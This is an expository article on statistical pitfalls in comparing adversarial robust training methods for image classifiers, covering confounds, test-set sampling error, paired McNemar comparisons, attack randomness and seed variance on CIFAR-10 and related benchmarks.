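# Confounds, Seed Variance and Reporting Standards in Comparisons of Robust Training Methods

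## What it means to say that one robust training method beats another

An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-studied case is image classification, in which a neural network sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. A change too small for a person to notice can make the network misclassify a photograph that it would otherwise classify correctly. Robust training methods prepare a network for such changes, usually by training it on altered pictures.

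New methods often bring small gains. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a paper on low-compute robust training, reports a lead of 0.46 percentage points over the best earlier method of its kind, averaged over four training runs. In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), a new loss function reaches 55.79%, compared with 55.19% for an established one. Gaps like these may come from the methods, but they may also come from luck, better tuning on one side, or a test that was too weak.

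### Attacks and robust training

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. The most common one for images lets the attacker change every pixel value by at most 8/255. Image files store the brightness of each colour at each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can move every value up or down by as many as eight steps. In symbols, the change $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The attacker usually knows the whole network, including its weights. The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. Security against such changes is narrow, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) calls it a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness.

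Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training as one optimization inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its correct label and $S$ for the set of allowed changes. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the loss largest (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss small even under that change (the outer minimum).

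Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated steps of the form

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has left the allowed range. For example, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel value that starts at 100 reaches 108 after four steps if the gradient stays positive. A fifth step would bring it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used ten such steps as their standard attack.

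PGD adversarial training uses this attack during training. For each batch of pictures, the program runs PGD against the current network, computes the loss on the altered pictures, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Most later methods use it as their baseline.

The best-known variant is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting errors under attack into two parts. Some pictures the network gets wrong even without an attack. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the boundary between two classes that an allowed change can push them across. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

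$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{x'} \mathcal{L}(f(x), f(x'))$$

The first term penalizes wrong answers on the unmodified picture $x$. The second penalizes any difference between the network's prediction $f(x)$ and its prediction $f(x')$ on the perturbed version. The weight $1/\lambda$, which later papers often write as $\beta$, sets how much the second term counts. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 on a small network, accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 44.68% to 50.64%, while accuracy on unmodified pictures fell from 87.01% to 81.72%. Two TRADES networks can therefore differ by about six points under attack solely because of this weight. In their main comparison, on a larger network, Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% accuracy under attack for TRADES and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Rice and colleagues later matched that lead by stopping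 plain PGD adversarial training early.

### Measuring accuracy under attack

Papers report two numbers for each network. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack. An attack can miss a harmful change, and Croce and colleagues point out that checking every allowed change is computationally intractable in general. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

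Some networks make the bound very loose. Under gradient masking, adversarial inputs exist but the gradients that PGD relies on are useless for finding them, so the network looks robust until someone tries a different attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to catch such cases without hand-tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. The first two are versions of PGD that halve their own step size when progress stalls, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are scaled up or down. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only queries to the network, without gradients. On more than 50 published networks,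 AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 networks.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test, and an adaptive attack designed for a particular defence can still find failures that AutoAttack misses. AutoAttack has nonetheless become the standard test, and RobustBench, the public leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, ranks networks by it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard for the 8/255 limit. The most robust has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy.

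### Three claims in one sentence

The statement "Our method achieves 51.2% robust accuracy, one percentage point more than the baseline" can support at least three different claims, and papers often switch from one to another without saying so.

A model claim concerns one released network with a particular set of weights. It holds if the network withstands, to the stated degree, the attacks that the threat model allows, regardless of how the weights were produced. Someone who wants to download and use a network needs only this claim.

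Leaderboards rank networks, so they support claims about models. In the top three that Croce and colleagues printed for CIFAR-10, first and third place went to networks from the same paper, at 66.58% and 64.64%. The two differed in architecture and in extra training images. The gap of about two percentage points is a real difference between the two networks, but it doesn't measure the effect of a training method.

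A procedure claim concerns what happens when someone trains a network from scratch. This takes a method, such as TRADES, and a training recipe, which covers all other settings, such as weight decay, learning-rate schedule, batch size, epochs and architecture. It also takes a random seed, which fixes chance elements such as the starting weights and the order of the images. A procedure claim holds if one method with its recipe gives more robust networks, on average over seeds, than another method with its own recipe. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, treated the general question of whether one learning algorithm outperforms another on a task, and found that the right statistical test depends on how many times the algorithms can be run. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in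 Machine Learning Benchmarks*, likewise distinguish the expected behaviour of a training pipeline from one specific fit.

A component claim is true if one named ingredient, such as an extra term in the loss, causes the gain. Testing it requires an ablation, a second set of runs with that ingredient removed and everything else unchanged. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) complains that researchers too often propose many tweaks without proper ablations. In its example from language modelling, a series of published gains credited to new network designs turned out to come from better tuning. A procedure claim could still have been true in such a case, since the new package may well have beaten the old one, even though the gain was credited to the wrong ingredient.

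*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) is better designed to support a claim about a single component. It tests an add-on module inside PGD adversarial training, TRADES and MART, with the same epochs, batch size, weight decay and learning-rate schedule throughout.

### An invented case

Suppose a laboratory adds a smoothing penalty to PGD adversarial training and releases a network with 51.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Outsiders spend months on adaptive attacks and cannot lower that figure. In its paper, the laboratory compares the network with a baseline run that reached 50.2%, and concludes that the new procedure is better and that the penalty is the reason.

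A second team then retrains everything enough times for the averages to settle. The new procedure averages 50.8%; the laboratory had trained ten networks with it and released the best. The baseline averages 50.9% when trained as its inventors specified, but the laboratory had run it only once, and for fewer epochs than its own method. With that shorter training, the baseline averages 50.3%. When the team removes the penalty from the laboratory's procedure, the average stays at 50.8%.

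The model claim is true, since the released network is as robust as the paper reported. The procedure claim is false, because anyone who adopts the new procedure should expect slightly less robustness than with the old one. The component claim is also false, because the penalty has no effect.

### What the reported gap contains

To say what went wrong in such a case, one needs the quantity that the comparison was supposed to estimate. Let $a(M, R, s, T)$ be the accuracy, under the worst allowed change, of a network trained with method $M$, recipe $R$ and seed $s$, measured on test set $T$. The effect of using method $A$ in place of method $B$ is then

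$$\Delta(R) = \mathbb{E}_{s,T}\left[a(A,R,s,T)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s,T}\left[a(B,R,s,T)\right]$$

The expectation is taken over seeds and new test images from the same source, and both methods use the same recipe. Bouthillier and colleagues define a broader target that also averages over training sets and repeated searches for good settings. The narrower target suits robust training, where nearly everyone uses the same training images and the question is usually about the method.

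The difference $\Delta$ between two methods depends on the training recipe $R$, so a method can win with one weight decay and lose with another, and a shared recipe favours whichever method its author tuned it for. Saying "A beats B" without specifying the recipe is therefore a claim about many values of $\Delta(R)$ at once.

The gap that a paper prints is $\Delta(R)$ plus everything else that differed:

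reported gap = method effect + recipe difference + budget difference + selection difference + attack difference + seed noise + test-set noise

Epochs, network size and training data are strictly part of the recipe, but they get a separate term because increasing them tends to help any method. The terms in the invented case add up as follows, in percentage points.

| Term | Source in the invented case | Size | Kind |
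|---|---|---|---|
| Method effect | the smoothing penalty | 0.0 | target |
| Recipe difference | the laboratory's other settings, slightly worse than the inventors' | −0.1 | bias |
| Budget difference | fewer epochs for the baseline | +0.6 | bias |
| Selection difference | best of ten runs against a single run | +0.4 | bias |
| Attack difference | none, by assumption | 0.0 | bias |
| Seed noise | one slightly unlucky baseline run | +0.1 | noise |
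| Test-set noise | one fixed set of 10,000 images | mixed into the other rows | noise |
| Reported gap | | +1.0 | |

Each of the four differences is a confound, meaning something other than the method that could produce the observed gap. These differences can be much larger than in this example. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the settings in about twenty papers and found that they were highly inconsistent and that a slightly different weight decay alone can lower robust accuracy by more than seven points.

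### Bias and noise

Noise varies from run to run and averages out. If single runs of the two methods have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the difference between their averages over $k$ independent runs each has a standard error of $\sqrt{(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/k}$, so quadrupling the number of runs halves the standard error. Zhang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training. This extra time is one reason why many comparisons use three or four runs, or only one. Seed noise can also be large. Training with the base method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* collapses in half of the runs, but the method does very well in the others.

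Bias stays the same size each time a comparison is repeated. Reporting only the best run is the least obvious example, because it turns noise into bias. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.25 points, a laboratory that always trains ten networks and reports the best gains an average of about 0.4 points in every paper. The attack term can move the gap between two methods in either direction. Each measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so it can only be too high, but the error in the gap is the difference between two such errors.

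Repetition also has to repeat the right thing. New seeds do nothing about test-set noise if every network faces the same 10,000 images. Bouthillier and colleagues put this in a formula. When $k$ runs share some arbitrary choice, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

where $V$ is the variance of a single run and $\rho$ the average correlation between runs. The first part vanishes as $k$ grows. The second approaches $\rho V$ and stays there. In their experiments, on ordinary training without attacks, averaging up to a hundred runs that differed only in starting weights gave at best about the precision of two full repetitions with fresh data splits and fresh tuning.

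Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a medical example of the same problem in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper about attack success rates for language models. They imagine a trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Enrolling more patients would make the estimated difference more precise but no more meaningful.

Running more seeds can even make matters worse, because it makes a biased gap look more certain. If the invented laboratory had averaged ten runs on each side, still with its shortened baseline, it would have found 50.8% against 50.3%. With a standard deviation of 0.25 points per run, the standard error of that gap is about 0.11, so the lead would be more than four standard errors from zero even though the penalty does nothing. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* reports 55.79 ± 0.06 against 55.19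 ± 0.23 over three runs each, a gap about as many standard errors from zero. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but seed noise seems an unlikely explanation for that gap. More seeds could not show whether the two sides also had equally good recipes.

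## Sampling error from a finite test set

A reported gap contains noise from the random seed and noise from the test set. The test-set noise is easier to estimate because it requires no retraining. For a single network, the published accuracy and the number of test images are enough.

### The error on one accuracy figure

A CIFAR-10 result rests on 10,000 photographs, and another 10,000 from the same source would have given a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The same assumption works for photographs. Let the score $s_i$ be 1 if the network still classifies image $i$ correctly after the attack, and 0 if it does not. If the network would survive the attack on a share $p$ of the whole population, each score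 has mean $p$. Since $s_i^2 = s_i$, the variance of a score is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Robust accuracy is the average of $n$ such scores, and averaging independent scores divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a robust accuracy of 55% on 10,000 images, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 / 10{,}000} = 0.0050$, or 0.50 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 54.0% to 56.0%. On 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.57 points and the interval runs from 51.9% to 58.1%. Narrowing the interval to half a point either way would take about 38,000 images.

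Small subsets are common because strong attacks are slow. Croce and Hein used all the test images for most of their evaluations, but only 1,000 for the much larger ImageNet. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images, so each accuracy has an uncertainty of up to ±3.1 percentage points.

More images will not help if the attack was weak, since the whole interval then sits too high.

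The formula also fails near 0% and 100%. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on defences for language models, one attack succeeded on none of 100 prompts. The formula would give a standard error of zero, as if the attack could not succeed on any prompt in the population. The paper instead uses Wilson intervals, which keep a nonzero width even at 0% and 100%. For 0 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

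A less visible assumption is that nobody chose the network for its score on these particular images. This is doubtful, because researchers have reused the CIFAR-10 test set for years. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes a reassuring check by Recht, a co-author, and others, who built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy generally dropped, but networks that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones. They measured only ordinary accuracy, without an attack.

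### Comparing two networks on the same images

Suppose network A has 55% robust accuracy and network B has 54%, both on the full CIFAR-10 test set. If the two figures were independent, their errors would combine as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2} = 0.70 \text{ points}$$

The one-point gap would then be 1.4 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.4 points. It would not be significant by the usual convention, which requires a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors.

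But the figures are not independent. Both networks faced the same photographs, and a test set with unusually many hard pictures would have lowered both scores. Much of that shared luck cancels in the subtraction. A paired comparison makes use of this by looking at each image separately. The attack makes a different altered picture for each network, but both start from the same photograph, and that is enough to pair the results. Here is one way the 10,000 images might divide:

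| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 4,900 | 600 |
| A wrong | 500 | 4,000 |

A alone wins 6% of the images and B alone wins 5%. On the other 89% the networks are both right or both wrong, and those images contribute nothing to the gap. Let $b$ be the number of images that only A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right. The difference in scores is +1 on $b$ images, −1 on $c$ images and 0 elsewhere, so the standard error of the average difference is

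$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = 0.33 \text{ points}$$

The same one-point gap is now three standard errors from zero, and the interval runs from about 0.35 to 1.65 points. An unpaired comparison would need about 4.5 times as many test images to be this precise.

McNemar's test reaches the same answer by counting only the disagreements. If the two networks were equally good, each of the 1,100 disagreements would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. One would expect A to win 550, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1{,}100}/2 \approx 16.6$. A won 600, which is 50 more than expected. In general,

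$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{100}{\sqrt{1{,}100}} \approx 3.0$$

and a value this far from zero would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. With few disagreements, it is better to compute the coin-toss probabilities exactly, as *0%, 45%, or 99%* does for its sets of 100 prompts.

Pairing does not make up for a very small test set. With the same percentages on 1,000 images, A alone would be correct on 60 and B alone on 50, and $z$ would be just under 1.

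The unpaired test can also indicate a difference where none exists. Dietterich simulated two algorithms with equal overall accuracy, each of which made more errors on a different half of the data. In some of these simulations, the test produced too many false positives. With real learning algorithms, its false positive rate was acceptable, but it had little power to detect real differences.

Pairing helps more when the two networks agree more often, meaning that both are right or both are wrong on an image. On 10,000 images, a one-point gap is significant if they disagree on no more than about 26%. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet networks in pairs, without attacks, and found that two networks agreed on 85% of images on average. Independent errors would have given 62%. There is less evidence for robust networks, but *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) suggests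 that they also tend to agree. It compared the losses under attack of two adversarially trained networks with different architectures on the same training images. The Kendall coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.78, so the networks agree on which of two randomly chosen images is harder about 89% of the time.

Language models seem to gain less from pairing, partly because the same model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the paired variance for two models is usually about $p(1-p)$, the variance of one model alone. At 55% accuracy, the two models would disagree on about a quarter of the questions, and a one-point gap on 10,000 questions would be barely significant, with $z$ about 2.

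### Publishing the result for each image

The two overall accuracies don't determine the number of disagreements. On a test set of 10,000 examples, accuracies of 55% and 54% could come from as few as 100 disagreements, with A correct on all of them, or as many as 9,100. McNemar's $z$ would be 10 in the first case and about 1 in the second. A reader with only the two accuracies has to use the unpaired error or guess.

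Miller recommends printing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. With the correlation $r$, a reader can compute the paired error from the separate ones:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

This covers only the comparisons in the paper itself. To let others compare a later method with A, the paper has to publish the score of every image. A string of 10,000 ones and zeros in the order of the test set is enough, and it fits in 1,250 bytes. If the test used a subset, the paper also has to publish the image numbers, because two networks tested on different subsets cannot be paired. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues fixed one random subset of 5,000 images and published its image numbers.

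Without such a file, a reader can try to download the network's weights and repeat the attack. The attack took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor for one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and colleagues timed. In their 2021 count, the shared collection of downloadable networks held only 39 of the 63 CIFAR-10 entries on the leaderboard for the 8/255 limit.

The missing information matters most on leaderboards, where readers can compare any two rows. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) warns that ranking without standard errors treats every difference as meaningful. In the evaluation by Croce and Hein, two neighbouring networks had robust accuracies of 49.25% and 49.12%, a difference of 13 images out of 10,000. That difference would be significant only if the two networks disagreed on about 40 images or fewer, which is hard to believe of two separately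 trained networks. One error bar per row would not fully solve the problem, because the paired error depends on which two networks are compared.

### Randomness in the attack

AutoAttack itself involves chance. It starts some of its searches from random points, and Square Attack chooses its changes at random. The same network can therefore get a slightly different robust accuracy on the same images when the attack runs again with a new seed. Wang separates the corresponding kinds of noise for language models with the law of total variance. With $x$ for the image and $\epsilon$ for the attack seed, it reads

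$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[s] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[s]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[s]\big]$$

The first part comes from the choice of images. The second comes from the attack, and it is zero if the attack succeeds on the same images with every seed.

Croce and colleagues measured the effect by running AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four networks. The last column below adds the standard error from the finite test set, calculated with the formula above. For the second network, the attack was limited in the total (Euclidean) size of the change to the picture instead of the change to each pixel value.

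| Test set and limit | Images | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation over attack seeds | Standard error from test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 10,000 | 62.82% | 0.016 points | 0.48 points |
| CIFAR-10, total size 0.5 | 10,000 | 78.80% | 0.000 points | 0.41 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 10,000 | 28.84% | 0.018 points | 0.45 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 5,000 | 25.31% | 0.010 points | 0.61 points |

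A spread of 0.016 points is less than two images in 10,000. For networks like these, the effect of the attack seed is negligible compared with that of the choice of test images, which is about thirty times as large in the first row. The software version also made a larger difference than the attack seed. Croce and colleagues found that different releases of the same programming library changed clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points, or eight images, probably because they resized pictures slightly differently.

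Four networks are a small sample, and there are exceptions. One defence had a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack, which fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. An image counts as broken if any run finds a harmful change, so repeated runs should be combined by keeping the worst result for each image rather than by averaging over attack seeds. Two runs could give the same robust accuracy but break different images, in which case the combined accuracy would be lower than that of either run.

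Randomized defences are another exception. They add a random element to the network, so the same image can get different answers. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack five times on several of these defences and found standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.85 points. The largest came from a defence that they could test on only 1,000 images.

Repeating the attack does not enlarge the test set, either. Five attack runs on 10,000 images give 50,000 scores, but the five scores for each image are nearly identical. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question as if they were answers to separate questions. Pooling the attack runs this way would wrongly shrink the standard error by a factor of more than two.

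Changing the training seed produces a new network, while changing the attack seed leaves the weights as they are. A paper that reports "± 0.02 over five seeds" should therefore specify which kind it means. If they were attack seeds, the small spread shows that the attack is repeatable, but not how much the training method's results vary.

### Two fixed networks

The paired test in the example supports a claim about the two models, that A withstands this attack on more photographs of this kind than B does. It would support the same claim even if A's advantage came from a lucky training run. Dietterich notes that McNemar's test does not directly measure variation from the choice of training data or from randomness in the learning algorithm, and he advises using it to compare algorithms only when both sources of variation are small. Of the five tests he studied, he nonetheless found it the only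 acceptable one when running the algorithms more than once is impractical.

Retraining can change results by as much as the gaps between the methods being compared. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times without adversarial attacks, changing only the seed, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set. If two methods were each trained once, retraining both could reverse their ranking.

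## Variation between training runs that differ only in the random seed

Seed variance is the spread in results between training runs that differ only in the random seed. It must be known to compare training methods and not just two trained networks. Seed variance is small and well understood for ordinary training, but most measurements for robust training rest on three to five runs, and at some settings a new seed can halve robust accuracy.

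### What a seed controls

The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the images, and the random flips and shifts that add variety to a small training set. Adversarial training usually adds another source of randomness because PGD, which generates the altered images, often starts from a random point within the allowed range. A new seed therefore also changes the altered images on which the network trains.

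Researchers disagree about which random choice affects training most. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which the starting weights had more effect than the order of the data, and another, by Bouthillier and colleagues, in which the order of the data had more effect. The ranking may not matter much, because Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can make two runs differ as much as a new seed does, although this depends on how long training lasts.

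*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that results can also vary between runs with the same seed. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then makes the sums differ slightly. In *DEVIATE*, Pham, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a 32-layer network eight times with the same seed on images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes one large gradient step instead of many small ones. Accuracy under the same attack averaged 93.6%, and the best and worst runs differed by 5.1 points. However, all of these networks scored below 0.1% under PGD, so the spread does not show how much results vary among networks that are actually robust.

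The case shows how misleading single runs can be. Over eight runs each, a wider network averaged 96.2% under the one-step attack, a statistically significant lead of 2.6 points. With one run each, the lead could have been as small as 0.2 points.

### Clean accuracy

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured the spread between seeds on a large scale for ordinary training. Picard trained the CIFAR-10 networks from scratch for 30 seconds or a minute each. The ImageNet networks all started from the same pretrained weights, apart from a new final layer.

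| Training | Runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 points | 89.01% | 90.83% |
| CIFAR-10, long | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 points | 90.14% | 91.41% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 50 | 75.48% | 0.10 points | 75.25% | 75.69% |

The standard deviation is a better summary of seed variance than the range, because the range grows with the number of seeds tried. The best and worst of the short runs differ by 1.82 points, and Picard notes that selective conferences publish papers on smaller gains. But the best and worst of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution lie about 7.7 standard deviations apart on average, which here gives 1.8 points.

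Picard worries that the field as a whole tries 10,000 seeds by accident, though few researchers do so on purpose. Someone who keeps adjusting a method and retraining it also samples a new seed each time, and reviewers then favour the submissions with the best results. Picard acknowledges that the experiment's CIFAR-10 networks were roughly as accurate as the best of 2016, and that better training might reduce the spread. However, the spread did not narrow after accuracy levelled off, so longer training alone would probably not remove it.

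### Why lucky seeds do not carry over

A seed that gives a high test score may have produced a better network or just one that happens to suit those particular test images. Jordan's 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs, which averaged 94.42% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, make it possible to distinguish these explanations.

If some seeds gave better networks, a run that did well on some images should also do well on others. Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and ranked the runs on the first half. On the second half, the top quarter of runs beat the average by only 0.02 points, and the best run was not above average.

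The next step looks at individual images. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify image $i$. Suppose that each run in effect tosses a separate coin for every image, with probability $\epsilon_i$ of an error. The variance of test accuracy between runs would then be

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i(1-\epsilon_i)$$

If errors on different images were independent, the standard deviation between runs would be 0.145 points, very close to the observed 0.149. Results for pairs of images are also consistent with independence. In one pair, 36.2% of the networks classified the first image correctly and 60.7% the second. If those errors were independent, both images would be classified correctly in 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%.

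The gap between the predicted 0.145 and the observed 0.149 measures how much the networks differ in quality. A better network would be right more often on many images, so errors on different images would tend to occur together, and the observed variance would exceed the coin-toss prediction. The excess is $0.149^2 - 0.145^2 \approx 0.034^2$. From the unrounded figures, Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of new images would vary between seeds by only 0.033 points. Picard had concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, but did not test the high-scoring ones on new images.

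Choosing the best seed by its test accuracy raises the reported accuracy but hardly improves the network. Repeated runs are still useful because a single run's accuracy on 10,000 images has noise of about 0.15 points, and averaging over seeds reduces it.

Jordan found exceptions in which the networks differed in real quality. After only four epochs (passes through the training data), the standard deviation in real quality was 0.52 points. It was 2.08 points for fine-tuning the language model BERT-large, which was unstable. Real differences also appeared when the test images came from a different source than the training images. For ImageNet networks, the standard deviation was 0.257 points on sketches, compared with 0.034 on the usual photographs.

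### Robust accuracy

Jordan did not test adversarially trained networks, and nobody seems to have repeated adversarial training thousands of times. Some papers report a few repeated runs in an appendix. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five runs each of PGD adversarial training and a version with softened training labels. *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) reports five runs of its method on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) reports four runs of two methods with an add-on called SNAP. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports three runs per method for attacks that change only a few pixels.

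| Training | Runs | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 52.6% | 0.18 points |
| The same with softened labels | 5 | 54.91% | 0.13 points |
| Self-distillation, uneven CIFAR-100 | 5 | 22.31% | 0.15 points |
| PGD adversarial training with SNAP, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 43.1% | 0.61 points |
| A cheaper variant with SNAP, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 39.2% | 0.74 points |
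| Four methods against few-pixel attacks | 3 | 61.2% to 65.5% | 0.2 to 0.7 points |

These figures are rough. If results follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.15 from five runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.09 to 0.43. With three runs, the upper end of the interval is more than six times the estimate. The attacks also differ between rows, and the first three rows use PGD rather than AutoAttack. A planning value of 0.3 points seems reasonable for stable training on CIFAR-10, but researchers making a careful comparison should measure the variation in their own runs.

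Jordan's coin-toss formula helps to interpret the table. If a run misclassifies image $i$ with probability $\epsilon_i$, two runs disagree on that image with probability $2\epsilon_i(1-\epsilon_i)$. When two runs disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ images, independent errors alone therefore give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/(2n)}$. On 10,000 images, disagreement on about 7% would be enough to explain the 0.18 points in the first row, so the seeds in that row may differ as little in real quality as they do in ordinary training. In the SNAP rows, where accuracy is 43%, independent errors cannot produce a standard deviation above 0.50 points, but the measured values were 0.61 and 0.74. That suggests real differences between seeds, although four runs are too few to be sure.

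Seed noise is not a serious concern for the softened labels, at least, because the gap of 2.3 points is about 23 times its standard error. Cho and colleagues did not repeat the methods they compared theirs with, so their appendix gives the spread only for their own method. Their main comparison reports the first of the five runs, at 22.42%, rather than the average of 22.31%.

### Runs that fall into two groups

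Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found a much larger effect of the seed in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. They trained the same network on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, changing only the seed, and compared two of the results.

| | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable run | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

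PGD ranks the two networks in the wrong order. The unstable one scores 4.3 points higher under PGD but is about half as robust as the other under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, because Square Attack, which does not use gradients, succeeded on many images where PGD failed. They had also used PGD to choose which epoch's network to keep, which favours epochs with gradient masking.

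They trained ten networks at each of several settings to see how often this happens. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. $\beta$ is the weight in the TRADES loss.

| Batch size | Learning rate | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 3$ | $\beta = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.01 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 128 | 0.05 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
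| 128 | 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

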